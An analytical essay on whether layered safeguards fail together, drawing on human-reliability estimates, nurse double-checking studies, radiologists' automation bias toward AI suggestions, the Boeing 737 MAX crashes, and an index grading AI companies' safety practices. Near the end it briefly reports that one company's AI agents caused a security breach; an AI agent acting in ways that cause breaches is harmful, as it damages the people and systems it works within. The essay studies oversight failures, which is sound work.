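The handbook has separate estimates for people whose job is to check. A person doing a routine check misses 10% of errors with a written list and 20% without one. The rate falls to 5% for an unusual, one-off check, because the checker is more alert, and to 1% if the checker has to take a measurement. If a second checker goes over the same work, the handbook assumes high dependence and a 50% chance of missing what the first checker missed. It advises analysts to give no credit for a third checker.

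These figures are largely extrapolated from data on factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects. In one experiment at an electronics plant, the first inspection caught 45% of the defects, and the next two each added about 15 percentage points, for a total of 75%. Three independent inspections that each caught 45% would together have caught 83%. Inspections after the sixth found essentially nothing. Swain and Guttmann expected repeated checks in a power plant to do worse, because the experienced inspectors in the experiment knew they were being tested and took it as a challenge.

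The estimates also assume that the check really happens. Swain and Guttmann describe a factory where an inspector was supposed to look up how tightly a part should be fastened, then watch the meter on the assembler's wrench. Instead, the inspector asked the assembler for the correct value. The assembler tightened the part without looking at the meter and relaxed the wrench when the inspector said it was fine. An analyst who gave this inspection the usual credit for catching 90% of errors would have underestimated the failure rate tenfold.

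### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the right medicine and dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the second nurse already knows that answer.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies and concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that two nurses make fewer errors than one. Only three of the studies were of good quality. One found a significant reduction in errors, another found none, and the third only measured how often nurses followed the rules. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* notes that most of the review's comparisons did not establish whether the nurses had checked independently. A later review,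 *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, cites Koyama and colleagues as finding double-checking ineffective, which is a stronger claim than they made.

Westbrook and colleagues (2021) had observers watch 298 nurses at a children's hospital give 5,140 doses. A reviewer who didn't know how each dose had been checked then compared the dose with the patient's records. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses double-checked more than 90% of these, but only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* also reports this gap between following the rule and checking independently.

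The odds of an error in these doses were 11% lower with a complete double-check than without one. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so primed checks may have helped somewhat or not at all. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether they worked better than primed ones.

The odds of an error were 29% lower when nurses chose to do an optional double-check, a statistically significant difference. Perhaps nurses pay more attention to a check they have asked for, as Swain and Guttmann assumed about one-off checks. The nurses who asked for checks, or the doses they asked about, may also have differed from the rest to begin with.

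*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison with a similar figure, which found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one nurse and 2.12 with two. If the first nurse was equally careful in both cases, the second nurse missed 71% of the errors, which is worse than THERP's high dependence. The researchers who made the comparison questioned whether such a small difference mattered to patients. The intensive-care study of antimicrobials likewise reports a 30% lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking, but only 260 prescriptions were double-checked, and 11 of those still had omissions.

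*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, provides weaker evidence, and its results are odd. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting five or more errors a year as units that double-checked every drug. But units that did no double-checks did not clearly differ from those that checked every drug. Differences in how readily the units report errors could easily explain this pattern.

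Some double-checks probably fail because nurses skip most of the steps. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff gave an opioid, the typical participant carried out only one of seven double-check steps. Fewer than half checked the dose, which was the most common step. Nurses' reasons for not following the rules include interruptions, heavy workloads, having no colleague available and thinking the check unnecessary. Several of these affect both nurses at once, so a busy ward can make the first nurse more likely to make a mistake and the second less likely to notice it.

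### Whether a second person can make things worse

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding people can reduce safety. He focused mainly on guards at nuclear sites, where the obvious response to a threat is to hire more of them.

One of his concerns is that an extra safeguard can add a new way for the whole system to fail. A guard might help thieves, for example. Suppose each guard has a 0.1% chance of being disloyal and one disloyal guard is enough for a theft. With 10 guards, the chance that at least one is disloyal is about 1%, and with 50 it is about 5%. Whether to hire more guards then depends on how much they help against outsiders.

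Sagan's second concern is shirking. People may take less care when they know somebody else is also responsible, and nursing researchers have also worried that double-checking diffuses responsibility. Swain and Guttmann had already considered this objection and thought it mostly a misconception. If a checker catches 90% of errors, the person doing the work would have to make more than ten times as many errors as they would alone for the checker to do more harm than good. Swain and Guttmann knew of no such case in the kind of work they studied.

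That is a good answer when the checker is good. But if the checker catches only 29% of errors, as in the older hospital comparison, a 41% rise in the first person's errors would cancel the benefit. Checking evidently still helped in that hospital, because the total number of errors was lower with two nurses, and that total includes any errors caused by the first nurse relaxing.

Sagan also warned about overconfidence, in which an organisation that trusts its backups takes bigger risks elsewhere. A hospital might assign nurses more patients because two of them check each dangerous drug. If the overworked nurses then neglected something else, counting errors per dose would not reveal the harm. Overconfidence is therefore the hardest of Sagan's three problems to test, and an experiment that only compares one checker with two will usually miss it.

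### People checking an AI system's answers

A person reviewing an AI system's answer is usually primed by it, because the answer is already on the screen. To find out how much the review adds, researchers have to compare how often the person is wrong when the AI is wrong with how often the person is wrong when the AI is right. The average accuracy of the person and the AI working together can't show this.

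In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong in the main set of 40 mammograms. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 45%.

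So if such a system were wrong on 10% of mammograms, an inexperienced radiologist and the system would both be wrong on about 8%. If the radiologist were wrong 20% of the time regardless of the suggestion, both would be wrong on only 2%. Some of this difference could arise if the mammograms with wrong suggestions were also harder to read.

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong on 55% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, slightly more than THERP would predict for an excellent reader under high dependence. Having radiologists record their own judgement before they see the suggestion removes the priming, but the radiologist and the system can still both misread a mammogram that is hard for both.

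## One false assumption across several institutions: the Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots, like radiologists, sometimes have to notice that a machine is wrong. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea shortly after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, false sensor readings made an automatic system repeatedly push the nose down, and the pilots lost control.

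A faulty sensor should not be enough to bring down an airliner. Boeing assessed the danger, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft, and the airlines trained their pilots. Any one of these safeguards could have prevented the crashes, but most of them relied on the same assumption, that pilots would recognise the malfunction and correct it within seconds.

### What MCAS did

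The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous model, and they tend to push the nose up further when it is already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this.

In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains how MCAS worked. A sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and this angle got too high, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they let go, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

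The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used one at a time without comparing their readings. One false high reading could therefore activate MCAS, which would keep activating for as long as the reading stayed high. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes.

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds in March 2016. According to the Ethiopian accident report, as quoted by AirInsight, MCAS could then move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, compared with 0.65 degrees at high speed.

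### An assumption from the regulator's own guidance

ThePrint reports that Boeing assumed pilots would notice an unwanted stabiliser movement within one second and react within three more. Boeing made similar assumptions for all its models, consistent with FAA guidance. One FAA circular told manufacturers to assume that a pilot would "take immediate action" to relieve heavy forces on the controls. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions were wrong even though they followed industry guidelines, according to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019).

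Boeing expected pilots to cope with an unwanted MCAS activation, so it rated the failure "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The "major" rating is for rare failures that make an aircraft harder to control or give the crew more work.

Boeing checked the rating by having pilots fly a simulator in which the stabiliser moved unexpectedly. But the NTSB found that Boeing did not simulate the sensor fault that would cause the movement. A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the wings are about to lose lift, and triggers warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The accident crews therefore faced several problems at once, rather than the single clear problem tested in the simulator.

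The crew was supposed to back up the sensor, but the sensor's failure also made the crew more likely to fail. Suppose a sensor reads falsely high on one flight in 100,000. If pilots fail to recover on one in 1,000 of those flights, the fault causes one crash in 100 million flights. If they fail to recover on two in three, it causes one crash in 150,000 flights, about twenty times the worldwide rate of fatal airliner crashes at the time. Two of the three crews known to have faced the fault crashed, though three flights are far too few to estimate a rate.

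Boeing told the NTSB that its pilots had assessed MCAS in a simulator, with the system moving the stabiliser as far as it could, but according to AirlineRatings, the Indonesian investigators found that nobody had simulated the full 2.5 degrees or repeated activations. Boeing had concluded that several activations were no worse than one, because the crew would correct each one before the next. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) calls this reasoning a fatal mistake.

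The rating also helps to explain why the design kept a single sensor. A "hazardous" or "catastrophic" rating would have required Boeing to analyse the possible causes of a failure in more detail. According to the Indonesian findings reproduced by AirInsight, such an analysis could have identified the sensor as a single point of failure. Because Boeing assumed that pilots would cope, it avoided the analysis most likely to show how much they would have to handle.

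### Delegated certification

The FAA lets large manufacturers do much of their own certification. Some Boeing engineers approve Boeing's work on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office oversees them. Most aviation authorities delegate in some way because they need the manufacturers' expertise.

After the crashes, the FAA asked a team of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals and knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently. The FAA's oversight office may have had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience with key parts of the aircraft. Boeing had not consistently updated its safety documents as MCAS changed, and information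 about MCAS was scattered across them.

Delegation made the FAA's review depend on Boeing in two ways. Boeing employed both the engineers who did the work and the engineers who approved it, and the FAA's own staff got most of their information from Boeing's documents. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team also heard reports of "undue pressures" on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA.

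Even a fully independent reviewer might have approved the assessment. The reviewer's job was to compare Boeing's work with the FAA's requirements and guidance, and the guidance contained the false assumption. Software testers have the same problem when they check a program's output against a faulty specification.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review team thought that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator is properly involved. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which followed in September 2020, put more weight on the conflict of interest for employees who represent the FAA. Inadequate regulator involvement and conflicts of interest both seem to be real problems, but ending delegation would not have corrected the guidance.

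### Manuals, training and a warning after the first crash

Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft of the pilots' operating manual. As a result, the FAA board that decides how much training pilots need was not fully aware of what MCAS did. FAA guidance also let Boeing put procedures in this manual instead of in the flight manual that the FAA approves, so Boeing could change them without FAA approval.

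Leaving MCAS out makes some sense if pilots don't need to know why the stabiliser is moving. They already had a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which was to turn off its electric motor with two cutout switches and adjust it by hand with a wheel. Boeing expected them to recognise an MCAS malfunction as a runaway and follow this procedure.

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure. Regulators did not order formal training, as Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports. The directive gave pilots better information but still relied on them to recognise the problem and act in time, and the second crash happened four months later.

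### Three crews

The Lion Air aircraft had suffered the same malfunction on its previous flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, with a different crew. The Indonesian investigators' *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2019) describes how the captain handed the controls to the first officer and worked out that his own instruments were wrong. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned them that the aircraft was diving. The captain eventually turned off the stabiliser's motor, and they flew on to Jakarta. According to ThePrint, the crew took three minutes and 40 seconds to turn the motor off, 55 times as long as Boeing had assumed.

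The crew on the next flight repeatedly countered MCAS with the trim switches but never turned off the motor. Towards the end, they stopped fully reversing its movements.

The Ethiopian crew turned off the motor about 35 seconds after MCAS first acted. They had not returned the stabiliser to a normal position beforehand, so they had to keep pulling hard on the controls to hold the nose up. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) includes a transcript of the cockpit recording, in which the first officer tries to adjust the stabiliser by hand and says it is not working. Shortly before impact, the crew apparently turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

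The Ethiopian investigators named MCAS as the probable cause and listed only MCAS-related contributing factors. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, objected that they had neglected the crew's actions. The BEA argued that the pilots had not carried out the procedures for the stick shaker and unreliable airspeed before MCAS activated, and that the captain had kept trying to engage the autopilot when he should have left it off. The crew also left the engines at takeoff power as the aircraft exceeded its maximum speed.

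The Ethiopian investigators replied to some of this in their analysis, which AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces. The same sensor fault had stopped the automatic throttle from reducing power, and the crew had no cockpit indication of this. In simulator tests with the stabiliser in a similar position and the captain pulling on the controls, the trim wheel was extremely hard to turn at both 220 and 340 knots. This suggests that slowing down alone would not have saved the aircraft. The tests do not answer the BEA's point that the crew should have used the electric trim more before turning it off, an option that Boeing's bulletin to pilots mentioned.

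The BEA is probably right that the crew's actions mattered, and a report that leaves them out makes it harder for airlines to improve training. But Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond was still wrong. The NTSB found that all three crews responded differently and none matched the assumption, including the crew that landed safely. A design that is safe only when pilots respond almost perfectly to a confusing emergency is unsafe, because some pilots eventually won't respond that well.

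### Failures in repair and maintenance

Some safeguards failed for reasons unrelated to the false assumption. An American repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor that Lion Air installed before the Denpasar flight. A check after installation should have caught the error but didn't, and the FAA later revoked the shop's certificate, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

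The crew from Denpasar could then have warned the next crew, but the captain's report left out important details. He listed three cockpit warnings but did not mention the stick shaker, the moving stabiliser or that he had turned off the stabiliser's motor. An engineer in Jakarta cleaned out the tubes that measure air pressure, skipped a required leak test and released the aircraft. KNKT points out that even the full official procedure would not have found the fault, because it did not include a test of the sensor's reading.

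The decision to carry on to Jakarta was also unusual. Boeing had records of 27 flights since 2001 on which a 737's stick shaker went off during or soon after takeoff. The crews turned back on 18 of them, diverted on three, and continued to their destination on only five, including this one.

| Safeguard | What it was meant to catch | What it relied on | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's hazard rating | Malfunctions that could cause a crash | Pilots reacting within seconds | The shared assumption |
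| Detailed failure analysis | A single fault that could set off MCAS | A severe enough hazard rating | The shared assumption, through the rating |
| FAA certification | Mistakes in Boeing's assessment | FAA guidance and Boeing's documents | The shared assumption, and poor information about MCAS |
| Manuals and training | Pilots not knowing what to do | Pilots recognising a runaway stabiliser | Mainly the shared assumption |
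| Sensor repair and testing | A miscalibrated sensor | Careful work by two maintenance companies | Its own reasons |
| Defect report and repair | A fault from the previous flight | A complete report and a suitable test | Its own reasons |
| FAA directive after the first crash | A second crash | Pilots recognising the malfunction in time | The shared assumption |
| The crews | The malfunction itself | A clear view of what was wrong | Alarms from the same sensor fault, and possibly weak training and teamwork |

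In *Lion Air Flight 610*, Molloy (2019) summarises the Indonesian investigators' conclusion as nine contributing factors, with Boeing's design as the catalyst and the others also necessary for the disaster. A system with backups should fail only when several things go wrong together, as they did here. But the maintenance errors explain only the first crash. The BEA thinks a bird strike probably caused the Ethiopian sensor to fail, while the Ethiopian investigators thought the cause was an electrical fault. On either account, the two crashes began with unrelated sensor faults in aircraft of the same design, and the remaining safeguards relied on the same assumption.

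### Was commercial pressure the common cause?

A popular explanation is that commercial pressure was the underlying cause of all of this. Boeing was competing with Airbus, and airlines wanted an aircraft that their existing 737 pilots could fly with little extra training. Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report* describes MCAS as partly a way to minimize retraining.

The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for the 737 MAX. It also found that Boeing employees had planned to play down the fact that MCAS was a new function, to avoid more certification work and training. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the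 FAA about this.

That test shows that somebody at Boeing had seen the assumption fail, and the company had a financial reason not to pursue the matter. Commercial interests can also explain the missing pages in the manual and the pressure on engineers who represented the FAA.

Commercial pressure on Boeing doesn't explain the FAA's guidance, which applied to every manufacturer. A joint FAA and industry study had already warned in 2002 that the methods for predicting pilots' errors were unsatisfactory. The NTSB also compares the two crashes with the loss of an Air France Airbus in 2009, when a rapid series of failure messages left the crew unable to work out that their airspeed sensors were blocked. There is also little reason to blame Boeing's sales targets for a sensor miscalibrated in a Florida workshop or an incomplete defect report in Jakarta.

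Pressure therefore explains why Boeing kept the assumption better than it explains where the assumption came from. Without pressure, Boeing's engineers could still have followed the guidance and reached the same rating, though they would have had less reason to ignore a test pilot who disagreed.

### What changed

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide in March 2019, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020. The FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022) lists MCAS's use of a single sensor and its repeated activations as the first two safety problems to fix. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The sensors differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian flight, so the new software would have stopped MCAS on both flights. MCAS can still act on false readings if both sensors are wrong in the same way, for example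 because both have frozen.

MCAS also now acts only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. These limits matter even more for the shared assumption, because pilots can still hold the nose up even if they take minutes to work out what is happening.

Simulator training, clearer checklists and a working alert for disagreeing sensors add protection, but they still depend on the crew. They are worth having because a trained crew may be the only safeguard left against faults that nobody has thought of. But better instructions can achieve little when the design stays the same, as the directive after the first crash had already shown.

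Some of the changes outside the aircraft made the institutions less dependent on each other. EASA's *B737 MAX Return to Service Report* describes how the European regulator made its own assessment instead of relying on the FAA's judgement. It widened its review to the whole flight control system, though it still had to get much of its information from Boeing and the FAA. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the individual engineers who act for it inside aircraft manufacturers. This gives the FAA more control over who does the checking, although these engineers still work for the company they check.

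To address the assumption itself, the NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alarm that a failure could set off, to develop better ways of testing how pilots respond, and to re-examine what its guidance lets manufacturers assume. It wanted the first recommendation applied to other airliners too, since Boeing's competitors could have relied on the same guidance.

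## Whether organisations that do one task well do others well

Boeing designed MCAS, rated its dangers, approved much of its own work and wrote the pilots' manual. When one organisation does so many safety tasks, the chance that they all go well depends partly on whether an organisation that is good at one task tends to be good at the others. If so, a failure at one task is evidence of failures at others, as Soares argues about humanity as a whole. One failure is much weaker evidence if quality varies from task to task within an organisation.

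### The O-ring theory

Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) gives a reason to expect good work to be concentrated in the same organisations. Kremer studied production in which a mistake in any one task can ruin the product. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because NASA launched it at a temperature that made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction.

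Kremer defines a worker's skill, q, as the share of the product's value that survives the worker's task on average. A q of 0.95 could mean a 95% chance of perfect work and a 5% chance of ruining the product. For a product that takes n tasks, and leaving out the contribution of capital,

expected output = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where B is the output per worker if nobody makes a mistake. Kremer assumes that different workers' mistakes are independent.

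Suppose there are four workers, two with a skill of 0.9 and two with a skill of 0.5, and each product needs a team of two. If the skilled workers form one team and the unskilled workers the other, the teams succeed with probabilities of 0.81 and 0.25, an average of 0.53. If each team has one skilled and one unskilled worker, each team's probability of success is 0.45.

Competition for workers puts people of similar skill on the same teams. Suppose a team has two members and succeeds only if both do their tasks correctly. Replacing a worker who has a 0.5 chance of doing so with one who has a 0.9 chance raises the team's chance of success by 0.36 if the other member's chance is 0.9, but by only 0.20 if it is 0.5. Firms that already have skilled workers can therefore pay the most for another one.

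The example fits the covariance formula for two safeguards. The average worker succeeds 70% of the time, and 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49. Matching adds a covariance of 0.04 to that product, and mixing subtracts 0.04. Mistakes within each team are still independent, so the correlation exists only for someone who doesn't know which team did the work.

If the two workers are backups for each other, mixed teams do better. The matched teams then succeed 99% and 75% of the time, an average of 87%, while both mixed teams succeed 95% of the time. Kremer notes that in such cases, as when two people fly an aeroplane, it is best to pair the most skilled with the least skilled. By the same reasoning, a hospital should avoid having its two weakest nurses double-check each other, even if that means splitting up its two best.

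Small differences in skill matter a great deal when there are many tasks. With 20 tasks, a firm whose workers each succeed 99% of the time gets all of them right 82% of the time, compared with 36% for a firm whose workers succeed 95% of the time.

Kremer supports the theory with some familiar facts. For example, secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks, as they would if the best secretaries worked with the best bankers. He acknowledges that each fact could have other causes.

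The theory may also not apply to safety work. Firms in the model compete for skill because mistakes cost them money, but an AI company may not bear most of the harm from a safety failure. The theory also requires employers to recognise skill. In a version of the model where they see only an imperfect test score, they match workers less well. Safety skill is probably hard to recognise, because a year without accidents may just be luck.

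Even a firm that hires well may not spread its talent evenly. Kremer shows that when workers can catch mistakes between stages, the most skilled end up at the later stages, where a mistake would waste more work. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure, and he painted the face and hands. An AI company could similarly put its best people on making models more capable and its weaker ones on security.

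### Eighteen management practices

The best measurements of organisations' general competence come from manufacturing. For *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2007), interviewers telephoned managers at 732 medium-sized firms in the United States, Britain, France and Germany and scored each firm from one to five on each of 18 practices, such as how it tracks performance, sets targets and promotes people. The interviewers did not tell the managers about the scoring and knew nothing about the firms' finances. This method later became the World Management Survey.

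Firms that were good at one practice tended to be good at the others. A single factor, which Bloom and Van Reenen label "good management", accounted for 48% of the variation in scores. The next factor, which accounted for only 7%, distinguished firms that were relatively better at managing people from those relatively better at managing equipment and the shop floor.

If every pair of practices had the same correlation r, the main factor's share would be (1 + 17r) ÷ 18. A share of 48% then implies a correlation of about 0.45.

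Part of this could be a halo effect, in which a good impression of a firm in one area raises its scores in others. To check the scores, the researchers interviewed a second manager at 64 firms, usually at a different plant and with a different interviewer. Firms' average scores from the two interviews had a correlation of 0.73, so a firm's score reflects much more than the impression one manager made.

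The repeat interviews suggest some halo effect. If an interview gave a firm too high a score for one practice, it probably gave too high a score for others. Measurement error made up 42% of the variation in scores for single practices and 25% of the variation in firms' averages. If the errors in the 18 scores were unrelated, averaging should have cut error's share to about 5%.

Errors of this kind raise the measured correlation between practices, and random errors lower it. A rough correction for both gives a correlation of about 0.6, which may be slightly low because some of the apparent error could be real differences between plants. With a correlation of 0.6, if scores follow a bell curve, a firm that is above average at one practice has about a 70% chance of being above average at another, compared with 50% if the practices were unrelated.

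Firms with management scores in the top quarter are also 3% to 7.5% more productive than those in the bottom quarter, though Bloom and Van Reenen do not claim that management causes all of this difference. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen estimate that management practices account for about 30% of productivity differences between countries and a similar share between firms within a country.

The survey covers practices that usually help a firm make money. It is good evidence that a company with clear targets also tracks its performance well, but weaker evidence that such a company would handle a rare danger well.

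### Hospitals, reactors and countries

The evidence from safety-related work is more mixed. When American hospitals began reporting standard measures of care, those that followed the recommended steps for heart attacks usually did so for heart failure too, but they were not reliably better at treating pneumonia. The same cardiologists often treat both heart conditions, which may explain part of the link.

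The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspections of nuclear plants rely on a version of the claim that organisations good at one task tend to be good at others. The commission assesses each plant in seven areas, including emergency preparedness and radiation protection. It treats human performance, finding and fixing problems, and staff's willingness to raise concerns as affecting all seven. This is plausible because a plant that ignores reports of leaking valves may well ignore reports about its alarms.

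It is less clear whether inspectors can spot such weaknesses in time. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC had considered the plant a good performer. The plant's managers had put off inspections and repairs for years, but the ratings had not revealed this general weakness.

Ratings of countries are even more closely correlated than the management scores. The World Bank's indicators for government effectiveness, the rule of law and control of corruption have correlations of around 0.9 with one another across countries. Critics suspect that some of this correlation is a halo effect, because the indicators draw on many of the same experts' and businesses' impressions.

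Countries rated as well prepared for a pandemic did not always respond well to Covid-19. The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second for preparedness, yet both had higher death rates in 2020 than most rich countries. Raw death rates are a crude measure of a country's response, because populations differ in age and some countries failed to count many deaths. Later comparisons that adjusted for both found that better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths, though the United States was a striking exception. So preparedness seems to help, but a high rating for laboratories and plans is weak evidence that a particular government will use them well.

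### Grades for nine AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the closest thing to a similar survey of AI companies. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, and seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains.

The risk assessment domain covers testing for dangerous abilities, and the current harms domain covers safety benchmarks, real incidents and military use. The safety frameworks domain covers companies' published rules for managing severe risks, and the existential safety domain covers their preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The other two domains are governance, which includes whistleblower protection, and information sharing. The overall score ranges from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

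| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | 0.88 |
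| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D− | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− | 0.33 |

Companies with high grades in one domain tend to have high grades in the others. With the letters converted to numbers, the average correlation between pairs of domains is about 0.85. That is far above the 0.45 for manufacturers' practices, although a domain grade combines several indicators and so should contain less random error than a score for one practice.

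The current harms domain fits the pattern least well. Its average correlation with the other five domains is 0.72, while those five have an average correlation of 0.92 with one another. Among the six lowest-ranked companies, current harms has almost no correlation with the other domains. For example, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai both got an F for risk assessment but did better than Meta on current harms.

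One likely reason is that the grade for current harms relies more on outsiders' measurements. Four of its nine indicators are results on safety benchmarks, and others cover incidents that journalists and courts have examined. Grades in the other domains depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, so a secretive company can get low grades in several domains even if it does some of the work well. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and it cannot verify most of the companies' claims.

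The institute also sent the companies a survey to fill gaps in the public record. The five that answered, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, also have the five highest scores. Better companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more to credit and is itself one of the ten indicators for information sharing.

A halo effect among the reviewers is another possible explanation. Bloom and Van Reenen's interviewers had mostly never heard of the firms they scored, but an AI expert grading OpenAI or xAI already has an opinion of the company. Reviewers also chose how much weight to give each indicator, so their general impression of a company could have influenced its grade.

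The institute could test for this. Not every reviewer graded every domain, so it could compare one reviewer's governance grades with another's risk assessment grades, much as the manufacturing survey compared separate interviews. If the correlation fell sharply, much of it probably came from individual reviewers' impressions. Outsiders cannot run this test because the individual grades are confidential.

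Nine companies is also a very small sample, and most of the correlation comes from the gap between the top three and the rest. Competence is not the only difference between the top three and most of the others. The top three have been among the industry's leaders for years, and outsiders have long pressed them to publish safety plans. Three of the other companies are Chinese and work under a system in which government rules and standards replace many voluntary commitments. The institute gave reviewers background on Chinese regulation to make the comparison fairer, but it could not remove the difference.

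A good policy does not always lead to good practice, even within one domain. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but they marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. They found similar gaps between policy and record at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, but the company's agents caused a breach the same month the Index came out.

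Whatever the grades measure can also change quickly. Between the winter and summer editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI also did not answer the survey, for the first time since the first edition, so less disclosure may explain part of its fall.

Competence at AI companies is probably general to some degree, as it is in manufacturing. Reviewers described xAI as having no clear decision-maker for safety, and it would be surprising if such a company were excellent at everything that requires safety decisions. But the 0.85 figure probably overstates how closely the quality of the underlying work is related across tasks. The manufacturing figure of about 0.6 is a more sensible starting point, and at that level a company could still easily do one safety task well and another badly.

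### Weaknesses common to all the companies

The Index also shows that there are some tasks that no company does well. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, and six of the nine failed. All the companies in the previous edition also got Ds and Fs in this domain, according to Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card* (2025).

The Future of Life Institute lists more specific gaps. None of the companies ran controlled experiments on how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had truly independent experts review its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. Even the companies with the best whistleblowing policies scored at or near zero on standards for investigating complaints.

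A weakness that all companies share equally creates no correlation between tasks when researchers compare companies, because there is no difference between the companies for it to explain. Suppose that half of all companies are careful and do each of five tasks well 90% of the time, and the other half are careless and do each well 50% of the time. Both kinds do a sixth task well only 30% of the time. The chance that all six go well is

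0.9⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 0.177

at a careful company and about 0.009 at a careless one, an average of 9.3%. Whether a company does well on the sixth task has no correlation with how it does on the other five, yet the sixth is the task most likely to go wrong at every company.

The two problems need different remedies. Making the careless companies as good as the careful ones would raise the average chance from 9.3% to 17.7%, but it would not help the companies that were already careful. Doubling the success rate on the sixth task would raise the average to 18.7% and the careful companies' chance to 35%. A company can often fix a weakness by copying a better competitor, as Mistral could by publishing a safety framework. Copying will not help with existential safety, because the reviewers found no explicit strategy even at the three leading companies.

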